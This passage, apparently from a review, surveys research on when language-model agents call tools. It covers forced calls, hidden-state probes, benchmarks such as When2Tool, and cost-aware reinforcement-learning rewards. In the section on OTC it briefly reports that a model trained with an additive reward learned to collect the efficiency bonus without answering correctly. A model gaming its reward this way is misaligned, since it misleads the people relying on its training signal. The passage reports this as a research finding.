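Studies disagree about whether requesting a format or enforcing it lowers scores more. Lee and colleagues found that the request alone accounted for most of the drop. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) found the reverse on 200 GSM8K questions. Asking for JSON lowered scores only slightly or even raised them, while software that blocked every token outside the format lowered them by 1.2 points on Qwen3-8B, 4.4 on gpt-oss-20b and 25.3 on Llama 3.1 8B. The choice of questions may explain the disagreement. Lee and colleagues used competition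 mathematics, graduate science and logic puzzles, and Fan also found that JSON made no significant difference on GSM8K but a large one on hard problems.

Forcing recent models to call a function can still greatly reduce their accuracy. In *Where Should the Code Go?*, Saluru, Song and Kumaran (2026) gave models a list of deliveries and sales and asked them to work out the stock on a given date and then any later shortages. In one condition, the model's only available action was to submit its answer through a function. In the other, it could choose whether to call the function. The table shows how often models got every answer about the later period right, at low and high reasoning effort.

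| Model | Forced call, low effort | Forced call, high effort | Free choice, low effort | Free choice, high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 mini | 76.0% | 34.9% | 86.5% | 93.2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 98.4% | 94.8% | 98.4% | 100.0% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 2.1% | 1.0% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 98.4% | 82.3% | 99.0% | 97.4% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 62.5% | 82.3% | 64.1% | 84.4% |

DeepSeek V4 Flash wrote an average of 1,695 reasoning tokens when it could choose whether to call the tool and 32 when it had to call it. Forcing the call effectively switched off its reasoning, at least with the provider used in this test. GPT-5.4 and GLM-5.3 Flash were almost unaffected. When Saluru and colleagues repeated one set of runs a few days later, the score changed by 8.9 points, so only the larger differences in the table are meaningful.

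A real tool brought a net gain in the same study. On the harder version of the task, where the reports arrive late, out of order and with corrections, being able to run code raised GPT-5.4 mini's score from 56.8% to about 92% and GPT-5.4's from 98.4% to 100%. *MathConstraint* (2026) reports a larger gain on hard combinatorial problems, where access to Python raised Claude Sonnet 4.6's score from 18.5% to 70.5%.

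Not all newer models, therefore, show the loss that Zhang and colleagues measured. Some still lose a great deal when the interface cuts off their reasoning, while others lose nothing, and on hard problems the benefit of code can far exceed the overhead. None of these studies includes the strongest models of late 2026 or repeats the full four-condition test on a current model.

### One more step before the answer

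Zhang and colleagues tried to recover some of the lost accuracy with G-STEP, a small classifier that runs when the agent is about to answer. It uses features such as the number of calls so far, signs of uncertainty in the text and the last tool result to estimate the probability that another step would help. If the probability is at least 5%, the software prompts the agent to recheck its numbers and make at least one more call. The researchers trained the classifier mainly on questions that the model answered correctly by free reasoning but incorrectly with the tool.

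On GSM8K questions that the classifier had not seen, G-STEP raised Qwen3-4B's accuracy from 50.64% to 69.12%. A version that also asked the model to reason in words before the next call reached 74.88%, which fits the idea that missing reasoning causes much of the loss. The larger Qwen3-32B rose only from 73.28% to 77.04%. On HotpotQA, the basic G-STEP gate added steps without improving accuracy. Qwen3-32B went from 83.02% to 82.90%, and GPT-4.1-mini from 86.37% to 85.81%.

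Even in its best case, the gate is hard to recommend, because Qwen3-4B scored about 82.6% on the same questions by free reasoning, without any calls. A gate that turned off the calculator would have done better and cost less. The 5% threshold is also so low that the gate may send back most answers, in which case a fixed instruction might work as well as a trained classifier. *Rethinking the Role of Tool Graph Memory in Multi-Turn Tool Use* (2026) includes such a control, an instruction to keep calling tools until the task is fully resolved.

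### Values that go missing between calls

Longer tasks add the difficulty of carrying the result of one call into another. Maekawa, Hassell and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Reliable Benchmarking*, built FuncBenchGen to test this. It generates made-up functions with meaningless names that each take certain inputs and return a three-digit number. To find a target value, the agent has to work out which functions feed into which others and call them in a workable order. A function that receives the wrong inputs returns a random number instead of an error message.

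GPT-5 succeeded on 72.5% of tasks that needed 5 calls, 38.2% of those that needed 10 and 15.0% of those that needed 20. If every call had the same independent chance of success, the 5-call score would imply about 28% for 20 calls, so the longer tasks were harder than compounding error alone predicts. GPT-5 almost never wrote a malformed call. In 80% of its faulty calls, it used a value it had not yet obtained, and in the other 20% it used the wrong number for a value it already had.

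Maekawa and colleagues then changed the functions so that each reply also listed every value found so far. All of these values were already in the agent's context. On tasks that needed 5 calls, GPT-5's success rate rose from 62.5% to 81.3%. Most of the other models improved too, but Gemini 2.5 Flash and Qwen3 gained little or got slightly worse.

Since the reminder added no information, GPT-5 must have been losing track of values that were already in its context. Software can supply such a list with little computation, although the list lengthens every later request. It would probably help little in Zhang and colleagues' GSM8K test, where agents with the real calculator averaged between 1.0 and 1.5 calls per question and so had few earlier results to lose track of.

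## Tests of whether models know when to call

To judge how well models choose when to call a tool, Wu and colleagues ran every question with the tool forbidden, with the tool required, and with the choice left to the model. They tested seven models on six tasks, three with web search and three with a calculator.

### Seven models with web search

In the main search task, a model writes a paragraph about each of 500 entities, such as people, places and products, taken from real ChatGPT conversations. GPT-4o splits each paragraph into claims and checks them on the web. The score is the share of claims that are correct.

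For comparison, the table adds a score calculated from the other figures, which is what a model would average if it made the same number of searches on randomly chosen questions. The last column gives the score with hindsight, which takes the better of the two answers to each question after both have been graded.

| Model | Never search | Always search | Own choice (call rate) | Random choice, same call rate | Hindsight (call rate) |
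|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.85 | 0.86 | 0.85 (32%) | 0.85 | 0.94 (39%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.61 | 0.76 | 0.72 (30%) | 0.66 | 0.81 (61%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.70 | 0.81 | 0.80 (56%) | 0.76 | 0.88 (51%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.68 | 0.82 | 0.82 (95%) | 0.81 | 0.87 (60%) |
| Gemma3-27B | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.80 (92%) | 0.78 | 0.85 (59%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.70 | 0.83 | 0.70 (0%) | 0.70 | 0.88 (51%) |
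| Llama3.2-3B | 0.58 | 0.70 | 0.70 (100%) | 0.70 | 0.83 (57%) |

Only GPT-OSS-120B and Qwen3-30B-A3B were clearly better than random at choosing when to search. Four of the other models searched on nearly every question or on none. Mistral never searched and missed a gain of 13 points.

Searching every time raised GPT-5.5's average score by only one point. The hindsight score implies that search added 9 points to the average by improving some answers and took away 8 by making others worse.

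Wu and colleagues sorted GPT-OSS-120B's answers by score into low (up to 0.1), middle and high (0.9 and above) bands, and counted a question as needing search if the unaided answer was not in the high band. Of the 350 questions that needed search, 154 moved to a higher band with it and 8 moved to a lower one. Of the 150 that did not, 48 got worse with search. Answers that start in the high band can only stay there or fall, and regression to the mean will lower some of them even if search does no harm.

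Some of the harm from search is real, though. Asked about "Sky Blue" without search, GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and scored 1.0. With search, it wrote about Coventry City, an English football club with that nickname, and scored 0.58 because it got some of the club's history wrong.

In a run with a different search engine, searching would have improved 173 of the 500 answers. The model searched on 79 of those questions and on 65 others, so 55% of its searches helped, compared with 35% if it had chosen at random. It did not search on more than half of the questions where searching would have helped.

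The scores depend on GPT-4o's judgement. Three annotators checked its verdicts on 100 responses and agreed with at least 92% of them. Wu and colleagues call this a limited check because the annotators almost always marked "agree", which reveals little about the difficult cases.

### Why no policy could reach the hindsight score

The hindsight score suggests that GPT-5.5 could gain at most 8 or 9 points by choosing better when to search. Wu and colleagues describe the score as an upper bound rather than a usable policy, because it requires seeing both results first. Even a perfect chooser who knew the true average effect of searching on each question would score lower.

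Suppose a model's paragraphs score 1.0 half the time and 0.7 the other half, with or without search. Every policy for deciding when to search then averages 0.85. But someone who sees the paragraphs written with and without search and keeps the better one ends up with 0.7 only when both score 0.7, which happens a quarter of the time. The hindsight score is therefore 0.925, even though search makes no difference.

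These invented figures are close to GPT-5.5's real ones. GPT-5.5 was also the only model that Wu and colleagues ran at temperature 1, a setting that makes answers vary from run to run. Much of its apparent room for improvement could therefore be due to luck. The other models ran at temperature 0, which makes answers nearly repeatable, but those answers can still be right by chance, and the grading also varies.

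When answers are simply right or wrong, and the two attempts are independent, the best real policy for a question succeeds with probability max(*p*₀, *p*₁), while hindsight succeeds with probability

1 − (1 − *p*₀)(1 − *p*₁)

If a model has an 80% chance of answering correctly with the tool and the same chance without it, picking the better of the two runs in hindsight gives 96% accuracy, assuming the runs are independent. Choosing with one set of runs and scoring with another avoids this inflation, as it does when sorting questions into easy and hard.

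The same problem affects any attempt to learn good choices from single runs. In *Agents' Last Doubt*, Liu, Jiao and colleagues (2026) copied an agent's environment at 1,036 decision points and tried every permitted type of action once from each point. They prove that rankings based on single outcomes can differ from rankings based on true averages. For example, if a search gains 5 points nine times out of ten and loses 60 points the tenth time, one run will usually favour searching, even though searching loses 1.5 points on average.

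### Required to use a calculator

Wu and colleagues' calculator tasks have exact answers, so the grading is less open to doubt. The tasks are GSM-Hard (school math problems with large numbers), products of two to seven numbers, and squares of numbers with 4 to 40 digits. Each cell in the table gives the model's score without the calculator, its score when it had to use the calculator, and its score and call rate when it chose whether to use it.

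| Model | GSM-Hard | Products | Squares |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 0.72, 0.75, 0.73 (29%) | 0.99, 1.00, 1.00 (66%) | 0.81, 1.00, 1.00 (100%) |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 0.66, 0.64, 0.65 (31%) | 0.90, 1.00, 1.00 (61%) | 0.11, 1.00, 0.99 (97%) |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 0.62, 0.57, 0.61 (63%) | 0.42, 1.00, 1.00 (97%) | 0.01, 1.00, 1.00 (100%) |
| Qwen3-30B-IT | 0.60, 0.56, 0.59 (56%) | 0.78, 1.00, 1.00 (100%) | 0.00, 0.95, 0.95 (100%) |
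| Gemma3-27B | 0.59, 0.55, 0.56 (94%) | 0.42, 1.00, 1.00 (100%) | 0.01, 1.00, 1.00 (100%) |
| Mistral3.1-24B | 0.52, 0.28, 0.51 (5%) | 0.31, 0.29, 0.29 (11%) | 0.00, 0.66, 0.35 (56%) |
| Llama3.2-3B | 0.18, 0.02, 0.02 (97%) | 0.17, 0.00, 0.00 (100%) | 0.00, 0.00, 0.00 (100%) |

On products and squares, the calculator brought most models close to a perfect score. On GSM-Hard, requiring it lowered the score of every model except GPT-5.5. GSM-Hard also involves hard arithmetic, but it consists of word problems, so a model must work out the right calculation and then use the result. Even judged in hindsight, the calculator was worth using on no more than about 8% of GSM-Hard questions for any model.

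GPT-5.5 got nearly every product right without the calculator but still used it on 66% of them. The calls could add at most one point, so in that sense the model overused the tool. Someone who needed the exact product might still want the check, since a local calculator costs little.

Llama3.2-3B would have done far better by never calling the calculator than by choosing when to call it. Given the choice, it called the calculator on 97% of GSM-Hard questions and scored 0.02, compared with 0.18 without the tool. When calls were required, using the calculator corrected 10 wrong answers and turned 219 correct answers wrong. On products, it corrected none and turned 166 wrong. Wu and colleagues attribute this to a failure to use the tool or its output properly.

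Mistral made a different mistake by not calling the calculator in many cases where it would have helped. On squares, the model got nothing right alone. The calculator would have corrected 656 of its answers, but the model did not call it for 305 of those.

The unaided scores may be too low, because Wu and colleagues capped every reply at 512 tokens. With a higher cap, a model could write out a long multiplication step by step. The cap also limits how much a model can do with search results.

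### Stated need and stated prices

Wu and colleagues also asked the models directly whether they needed help, without describing the tool. GPT-OSS-120B's calls largely followed its replies, but GPT-5.5 sometimes called the tool after replying that it needed no help. Small changes in wording, such as "Do you know the answer?" instead of "Do you need help?", noticeably changed the replies. The replies are therefore a poor guide to whether a model will call the tool.

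In another test, Wu and colleagues gave the models a price per search and a total budget of $10,000 for 500 questions. Most models searched less as the price rose, but they still exceeded the budget, even when the prompt stated the number of searches left. When the models had to work out that number themselves, none stayed within the limit. Software can enforce the cap, but it still matters which questions the models use their searches on.

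### Eighteen environments with easy and hard versions

*LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (Sun, Liu and colleagues, 2026) introduces When2Tool, a test set for studying the decision to call a tool under more controlled conditions. It has 18 environments, each with its own tools, and covers three reasons a model might need a tool.

| Source of need | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
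| Scale of computation | 20 + 20 | (810 × 87) − 85 + 178 | A product of two 11- or 12-digit numbers |
| Missing knowledge | The capital of France | The chemical symbol for tin | A fact about an invented organisation |
| Long procedures | The output of a one-line program | The output of a short loop | The output of a program with dozens of steps |

In 15 of the 18 environments, each task is a single problem. In the other three, a task is a chain of three problems, each building on the previous answer. The tools run offline and the answers are exact, so scores don't depend on varying search results or a model's grading. Sun and colleagues tested four Qwen3 models, with 1.7 to 32 billion parameters, and two Llama models, with 8 and 70 billion. Without tools, the six models solved an average of 69% of easy tasks, 54% of medium ones and 16% of hard ones.

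With tools available and no advice on when to use them, the models made about 2,100 to 4,400 calls on the 2,250 single-problem test tasks. Llama 3.3 70B made 1,482 calls on 750 easy tasks, though it could solve most easy tasks without any.

An obvious remedy is to tell the model that tools are expensive and that it should use them sparingly. Sun and colleagues measured how much accuracy this lost per saved call. For Qwen3-4B, the loss was 17.3 points on easy tasks, 24.1 on medium ones and 42.4 on hard ones, or about 42 fewer right answers for every 100 calls saved on hard tasks. The figure should be higher on hard tasks, because it is roughly the average utility of the removed calls, and calls help more when tasks are hard. The fault is that the prompt removed so many useful calls instead of only those the model could do without.

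The same instruction worked much better on other models. Llama 3.3 70B made 22% fewer calls and its accuracy rose by about a point, while Qwen3-32B made 20% fewer and lost 0.8 points. Qwen3-4B made 77% fewer calls and lost 18.5 points, so part of the difference is that it cut its calls much more.

Sun and colleagues also told the models to reason about whether they needed a tool before acting. This made some of the Qwen models more selective, but they used more tokens and still lost many right answers on hard tasks. Both Llama models got much worse. Llama 3.1 8B fell from 79.5% to 31.2%, and Llama 3.3 70B from 83.1% to 47.9%, because they wrote that they would call a tool but almost never produced a valid call. These drops are therefore weak evidence of how well the Llama models judged whether they needed a tool.

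### Reading need from hidden states

The title of Sun and colleagues' paper makes the stronger claim that models already know when to call a tool, even if they don't act on that knowledge. The evidence comes from the numbers inside the model.

A language model represents each token as a list of numbers, which successive layers update using the surrounding text. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state. The model uses the hidden states at the end of the prompt to start its reply, so they may contain information about how hard the question is for the model.

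A probe is a small separate classifier that looks for this information. To build one, researchers first run the model on many questions without a tool and label each question 1 if the model fails and 0 if it succeeds. They then record the hidden state *h* at the last token of each prompt, before the model has written anything. Finally, they fit a set of weights *w* and a constant *b* so that

*p* = 1/(1 + e^−(*w*·*h* + *b*))

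is high for questions labelled 1 and low for the others. The product *w*·*h* means multiplying each number in the state by its weight and adding up the results. If a state had only two numbers, 1.5 and 0.5, with weights 2 and −1 and *b* = 0, the sum would be 2.5 and *p* would be 0.92, a strong prediction that the model needs the tool.

Sun and colleagues combined the states from every layer, which gives 94,720 numbers for Qwen3-4B. With so many numbers and only 900 training questions, a probe can easily fit chance patterns. They limited this by penalising large weights, and evaluated the probe on the 2,250 test tasks.

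Their measure was AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. AUROC is the probability that the probe gives a higher score to a random question the model fails without the tool than to a random question it gets right without it. A value of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The six models' probes scored between 0.89 and 0.96.

This shows that the hidden states contain enough information to predict whether a tool is needed on these tasks, but a probe might be relying on surface cues, such as long numbers or unfamiliar names. Easy and hard tasks in When2Tool differ in these ways. The probes still reached between 0.83 and 0.96 within each difficulty level, so they didn't rely only on telling easy tasks from hard ones. But Sun and colleagues acknowledge that they haven't ruled out surface cues.

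Results on more natural questions suggest such cues matter. On six sets of search questions, AUROC for Qwen3-4B ranged from 0.64 to 0.84, even after training on questions from the same set. Wu and colleagues trained similar estimators of need on the last layer of six open models, and AUROC across their three search tasks ranged from 0.50 to 0.88, with an average of 0.68. *Beyond the Black Box* (2026) reports that its probes correctly classified about 75% of agent steps for GPT-OSS and 71% for Gemma, where about half the steps required a tool.

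In *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use*, Cheng, Fan and colleagues (2026) compared arithmetic with factual questions. They ran four small Qwen and Llama models ten times on each question without a tool, and counted a question as needing one if the model failed even once. Probes could detect this need fairly well for arithmetic, where longer expressions are visibly harder, but less well for factual questions, whose wording gives little sign of difficulty.

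The models' decisions to call or not call differed from this measure of need on 26.5 to 54.0% of arithmetic questions and 30.8 to 41.8% of factual ones. On arithmetic, Qwen3-8B mostly called too often and Llama-3.2-3B too rarely. Ten runs are better than one, but counting a call as needed after a single failure is strict. A model that gets a question right 95% of the time has a 40% chance of failing at least once in ten runs. Many of the "missed" calls might therefore have added little.

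Cheng and colleagues also trained probes to predict whether the model would call a tool. In the last layers, just before the reply begins, the probe weights for need and for calling point in nearly unrelated directions. In most of the mismatches they traced, the probe correctly predicted whether a tool was needed, but the model did the opposite. *How Do Agentic LLMs Decide to Call Tools?* (2026) supports part of this account, finding that a compact pattern of activity, shared across prompts, controls whether the model starts its reply with a tool call.

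A probe can find information that the model doesn't use, so saying that the model "knows" when to call a tool overstates the result. The practical question is whether other software can use that information.

### Acting on the probe

Sun and colleagues' method, Probe&Prefill, uses the probe to choose the opening words of the model's reply. If *p* is below a set threshold, the software writes "I can solve this directly without using a tool." Otherwise it writes that the model needs a tool. The model then continues the reply and can still do the opposite. Raising the threshold reduces the number of calls. The probe adds less than a millisecond, because the model has to process the prompt anyway.

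At a threshold of 0.5, the method cut calls by an average of 38%, though the reduction varied widely, and lowered accuracy by 1.7 percentage points.

| Model | Calls per task by default | Accuracy change, "use sparingly" | Accuracy change, probe | Calls cut by probe |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-1.7B | 1.20 | −18.0 points | +0.1 points | 21% |
| Qwen3-4B | 0.94 | −18.5 | −0.7 | 38% |
| Qwen3-14B | 0.98 | −16.3 | −1.3 | 45% |
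| Qwen3-32B | 1.07 | −0.8 | −4.0 | 52% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.65 | +2.0 | −9.8 | 36% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 1.95 | +1.1 | +5.2 | 34% |

For the Qwen models, the probe gives higher accuracy than the prompt at a similar number of calls. With Qwen3-14B, the sparing prompt gave 77.3% accuracy with 1,020 calls, while the probe at a higher threshold gave 85.8% with 907. The probe also did better than asking Qwen3-4B whether it could solve the task alone. At about 0.76 calls per task, accuracy was 90.4% with the probe and 87.1% with the question.

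Llama 3.1 8B did clearly better with the prompt, scoring 81.4% with 2,868 calls, than with the probe, scoring 68.9% with 2,770. Llama 3.3 70B gained 5 points with the probe, but changing the threshold barely affected its results. It made about 2,800 to 3,000 calls and scored between 88% and 89% whether the software told it to use a tool on most tasks or on few, so the gain can't come from the probe choosing the right tasks. The added opening sentence may have helped in some other way, such as by making valid calls more likely.

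On the chained tasks, the probe mostly reduced calls by Qwen models but increased calls by Llama models. With the probe at its best threshold, Llama 3.1 8B made 35% more calls and its score rose from 40.2% to 60.2%. When each step depends on the last, making too few calls can lower scores more than making too many.

Sun and colleagues report that the probe cut searches by up to 56% on the search questions without lowering accuracy. The largest cut was on 2WikiMultihopQA, whose questions need facts from several articles. Searches there fell from 670 to 297, and accuracy rose from 36.4% to 39.2%. Surprisingly, a prompt saying that tool use was mandatory cut searches almost as much, to 312, with accuracy at 36.0%. The model answered eight more of the 250 questions correctly with the probe than with the prompt. That difference may be partly luck, because it is small and the reported threshold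 was the best of five on the same test questions.

Cheng and colleagues also used their probe to make the model start a call or prevent it from starting one. On arithmetic, mismatches between whether the model called a tool and whether it needed one fell from 42% to 9% for Qwen3-8B and from 38% to 15% for Llama-3.1-8B. These figures don't measure the accuracy of the final answers, and a call that matches need can still make an answer worse.

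### Why utility is harder to predict than need

On GSM-Hard, Mistral called the calculator on 5% of questions without outside control and scored 0.51. When Wu and colleagues used their need estimator to control the calls instead, Mistral called the calculator on 43% of questions and scored 0.43, because it used the calculator badly. On the search task about entities, where searching helped Mistral a great deal, the same kind of estimator raised its score from 0.70 to 0.79.

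The hidden state before a call reflects the model and the question, but not the tool's result, which doesn't exist yet. A need estimator helps to find *p*₀ in the earlier formula for repaired and spoiled answers, but it provides little information about the repair rate *r* or the spoiling rate *s*. For Llama3.2-3B with a calculator, *r* was close to zero and *s* was above 90%, so even a perfect estimate of need would have led to bad calls.

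In *CoBRA*, Zou, Liu and colleagues (2026) compared the answers that two specialised versions of one small model gave with and without retrieval. Retrieval was the better choice much more often on TriviaQA, a set of trivia questions, than on 2WikiMultihopQA, even though the 2WikiMultihopQA questions take more steps to answer.

Wu and colleagues also trained estimators of utility. Averaged over six open models and three search tasks, these estimators had an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.68 for estimators of need. Adding a description of the tool to the input lowered the utility average to about 0.61. A description such as "search the web for current information" doesn't indicate that a search for "Sky Blue" will return a football club.

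Noise in the labels probably explains some of the gap. Utility is the difference between two measured scores, so it contains the random variation of both, while need contains the variation of only one. A utility estimator trained on single runs therefore partly fits noise. Repeated runs would give cleaner labels, but each extra run with the tool requires another call.

When2Tool largely avoids the problem because its tools return correct answers to valid calls. A model that can use the tools properly will nearly always benefit from calling one when it needs to, so a probe for need is close to a probe for utility. This is a fair model of a calculator used competently, but not of a search on the open web.

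## Training and budgets that change how often agents call

Developers can use a probe to steer a model's tool calls from outside, train the model to call tools less often, or limit its calls while it works. To test training or limits, researchers change how often an agent calls tools and check whether it still succeeds. If calls fall by half and accuracy stays the same, the agent can manage without the missing calls, though training may also have taught it to do the tool's work itself.

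### The study that named tool overuse

In *SMART*, Qian, Acikgoz and colleagues (2025) named tool overuse and gave a formula for measuring it. If a model can answer a share α of all questions correctly without tools, but calls a tool anyway on a share β of those, its overuse rate is αβ. For example, a model that can answer 80% of questions alone and calls a tool on half of those has an overuse rate of 40%. Llama 3.1 8B had an overuse rate above 50% on GSM8K.

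They also gave two early agent systems, XAgent and AgentGPT, 50 GSM8K questions that need no tools and told them to use tools only when necessary. XAgent used its file system 35 times, sometimes just to save a result again. Both systems took about ten times as long as the GPT model alone.

To reduce unnecessary tool calls, Qian and colleagues fine-tuned models on worked examples. Each of about 5,000 training questions mixed steps that need a tool with steps that don't, and GPT-4o wrote the solutions, explaining at each step why a tool was or wasn't needed. For instance, a model can recall that Tim Cook is associated with Apple but has to search for the company's newest chip. The trained models used tools 24% less, and Qian and colleagues report that performance improved by over 37%. On two test sets from outside the training data, the models maintained their accuracy with a fifth of the calls.

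The examples are a flawed way to teach a model its own limits, because GPT-4o decided which steps needed a tool. A 7-billion-parameter model and a 70-billion-parameter model were trained on the same labels, even though they differ in which steps they can do without a tool. The models were also trained to imitate GPT-4o's solutions, which could have raised their accuracy regardless of what they learned about tools.

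### Rewarding only the final answer

In reinforcement learning, the model tries each training question several times, software scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. The score usually depends only on the final answer, so a right answer scores the same after one call as after six, and the model isn't rewarded for dropping unneeded calls. This amounts to setting the cost *c* to zero in the earlier decision rule, which makes a call worthwhile if it raises accuracy at all.

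Zeng and colleagues trained three Qwen2.5 models this way on competition mathematics, with a Python interpreter as the tool and a limit of 16 calling rounds. During training, the 7B model went from 2.2 to 6.8 calling rounds on AIME questions. All three models ended up making more calls than the maximum that Zeng and colleagues estimated a correct solution should take.

They then continued training with a reward that also depends on efficiency. A wrong answer scores −1, and a right one scores 1 minus 0.05 per call. The table shows accuracy, with the average number of calling rounds in brackets.

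| Model and reward | GSM8K | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, before training | 60.7% (1.5) | 10.4% (1.4) | 2.9% (1.5) |
| Final answer only | 92.3% (2.2) | 40.0% (4.5) | 23.3% (8.6) |
| Answer and efficiency | 92.4% (0.3) | 35.8% (2.3) | 24.2% (2.5) |
| Qwen2.5-32B, before training | 91.4% (1.0) | 23.3% (1.4) | 15.0% (1.4) |
| Final answer only | 94.1% (0.5) | 56.9% (3.2) | 54.7% (4.1) |
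| Answer and efficiency | 94.9% (0.1) | 59.2% (1.5) | 53.3% (1.7) |

Zeng and colleagues reported savings of 66.7% for the 7B model and 60.7% for the 32B model. Average accuracy fell by about one point for the 7B model and rose by about half a point for the 32B model. The 7B model's 4.2-point drop on AIME 2024 could be noise, since the test has only 30 questions and the score ranged from 40.0% to 53.3% in other runs that changed the group size and sampling temperature. Liu, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On Effectiveness and Efficiency of Agentic Tool-calling and RL Training*, also found that tool-calling scores can shift substantially with the random seed or the system prompt.

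Training on the final answer alone doesn't always increase calls. The 32B model's calls on GSM8K fell by half. In *OpenThinkIMG* (2025), where a model learned to use image tools by reinforcement learning, calls fell from about 0.63 per question to between 0.10 and 0.12. *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* describes models that used tools too little. Under standard training, they tried tools in only about 30% of attempts, and on about 40% of questions every attempt that used a tool was wrong. A reward for right answers encourages calls that help and discourages calls that hurt, but it doesn't affect calls that make no difference, which an explicit penalty can remove.

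### How large the penalty should be

One simple cost-aware reward is

reward = *y* − λ*k*

where *y* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, *k* is the number of calls, and λ is the penalty for each call. Suppose a model is training on three kinds of question. It gets a familiar fact right 97% of the time alone and 98% with a search. An obscure fact goes from 30% to 80% with one search. A question that depends on a chain of four facts goes from 5% to 65%, but only after four searches. The table gives the average reward for each choice.

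| Question | No search | Search, λ = 0 | Search, λ = 0.1 | Search, λ = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar fact | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Obscure fact | 0.30 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.60 |
| Chain of four facts | 0.05 | 0.65 | 0.25 | −0.15 |

With no penalty, the model earns slightly more by searching for the familiar fact. At a penalty of 0.1, it does best by answering that question from memory and searching for the other two. At 0.2, it still searches for the obscure fact but earns more by guessing on the chain, where its accuracy falls from 65% to 5%. In principle, the penalty should equal the cost of a call divided by the value of a right answer, so a search that costs $0.05 towards an answer worth $0.50 gives λ = 0.1.

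Penalizing calls too early in training can also stop a model from searching before it has learned to do it well. Such a model might reach only 30% on the chain, which would earn −0.10 even at λ = 0.1. Zeng and colleagues reduced this risk by adding their penalty only after the models had finished training on the final answer. Their reward also keeps right answers well above wrong ones, with 0.2 for a right answer after 16 calls and −1 for a wrong answer.

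Even a small penalty per call can have a large effect, because many training methods compare attempts at the same question. They subtract the group's average score from each attempt's score and divide by the standard deviation. Suppose a correct answer earns 1 point, each call subtracts 0.05, and four attempts are all correct, three with one call and one with three. The scores are 0.95, 0.95, 0.95 and 0.85. After the adjustment, the first three become +0.58 and the last becomes −1.73, so training makes a correct solution much less likely. Cutting the penalty to 0.005 gives the same adjusted scores, because the division cancels the change.

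Fang and Sun (2026), in *AdaTIR*, call this sign reversal. The penalty is partly meant to make the three-call solution rarer, but it discourages two unnecessary calls as strongly as a wrong answer. *AdaTIR* adjusts for accuracy and efficiency separately and limits the efficiency adjustment so that it can't outweigh the accuracy one. It also drops the efficiency penalty on questions that the model nearly always fails. With a 7B model, calls on GSM8K fell from 0.83 to 0.02 per question while accuracy rose from 91.0% to 92.8%. On AIME 2024, calls fell from 2.02 to 1.45 and accuracy rose from 33.8% to 37.1%, but on AMC23, another competition set, accuracy fell from 74.7% to 72.3%.

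Fang and Sun's method also beat ordinary training by 4.8 points on AIME 2024 with the tool switched off, so the model had become better at doing the mathematics itself. Some of the calls it no longer makes may have been useful before.

### Pairs of good and better answers

Zeng and colleagues' other remedy, which doesn't need a penalty, trains on pairs of attempts at the same GSM8K training question. They collected many attempts and paired correct solutions that used zero or one call with attempts that used far more. Training then made the solution with fewer calls more likely relative to the other attempt.

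This produced the 82.8% saving, which applies to one model, ReTool-32B. That model made about three rounds of calls per question, so there were many to cut. Its accuracy rose from 87.3% to 94.2% on GSM8K, from 50.0% to 53.3% on AIME 2024, and from 36.7% to 43.3% on AIME 2025. For Qwen3-8B the saving was 22.7%. Its GSM8K accuracy rose from 86.1% to 89.6%, but its AIME accuracy fell 10 points on one year's questions and rose nearly 7 on the other's.

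### Fewer searches with OTC

Wang, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Acting Less is Reasoning More*, introduced OTC, short for optimal tool calls. It multiplies the score for a right answer by a factor that shrinks as calls increase. In one version the factor after *m* calls is

cos(*m*π / (2*m* + *c*))

where *c* is a constant, which they set to the maximum number of calls. With *c* = 4, a right answer earns 1 with no search, 0.87 with one, 0.71 with two and 0.5 with four. A wrong answer earns nothing however few calls it took. When Wang and colleagues added the two scores instead of multiplying them, the model learned to collect the efficiency bonus without getting the answer right.

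Multiplying preserves the incentive to make calls on hard questions. In the chain example, four searches would earn 0.65 × 0.5 = 0.33, far more than the 0.05 for guessing. But it can remove that incentive on moderately difficult questions. A model that is right 80% of the time alone and 90% with one search would earn 0.80 without the search and 0.78 with it, so it would learn to skip the search and lose 10 points of accuracy.

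Wang and colleagues compared OTC with training on the final answer alone, using two standard algorithms, PPO and GRPO. The tool was a search engine for the first two tests below and a code interpreter for AIME. Natural Questions, one of the search tests, is a set of factual questions that people typed into Google.

| Model and algorithm | Test | Accuracy, final answer only → OTC | Calls per question |
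|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | Natural Questions | 44.9% → 44.6% | 3.28 → 1.04 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, PPO | HotpotQA | 38.0% → 38.3% | 3.74 → 1.46 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | Natural Questions | 40.3% → 35.5% | 1.74 → 1.01 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, PPO | HotpotQA | 27.9% → 26.0% | 1.72 → 1.03 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | AIME 2024 | 36.7% → 36.7% | 2.1 → 0.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, GRPO | AIME 2025 | 26.7% → 23.3% | 2.1 → 0.8 |

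OTC's two headline figures, a 68.3% cut in tool calls and a 215.4% rise in "tool productivity", both come from the first row. Tool productivity is the number of right answers divided by the number of calls. This ratio can mislead, because a model with 10% accuracy that made one call for every ten questions would score more than twice as high as the OTC model in that row.

Wang and colleagues tested the 3B model trained with PPO on seven question sets. It averaged between 1.01 and 1.05 searches per question on every set, including those whose questions depend on several facts. It seems to have learned to search about once whatever the question, and its accuracy fell on six of the seven sets. The 7B model varied its searches more, averaging about one on simple factual questions and nearly two on MuSiQue, whose questions need two to four facts.

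### What Metis's 98% and 2% refer to

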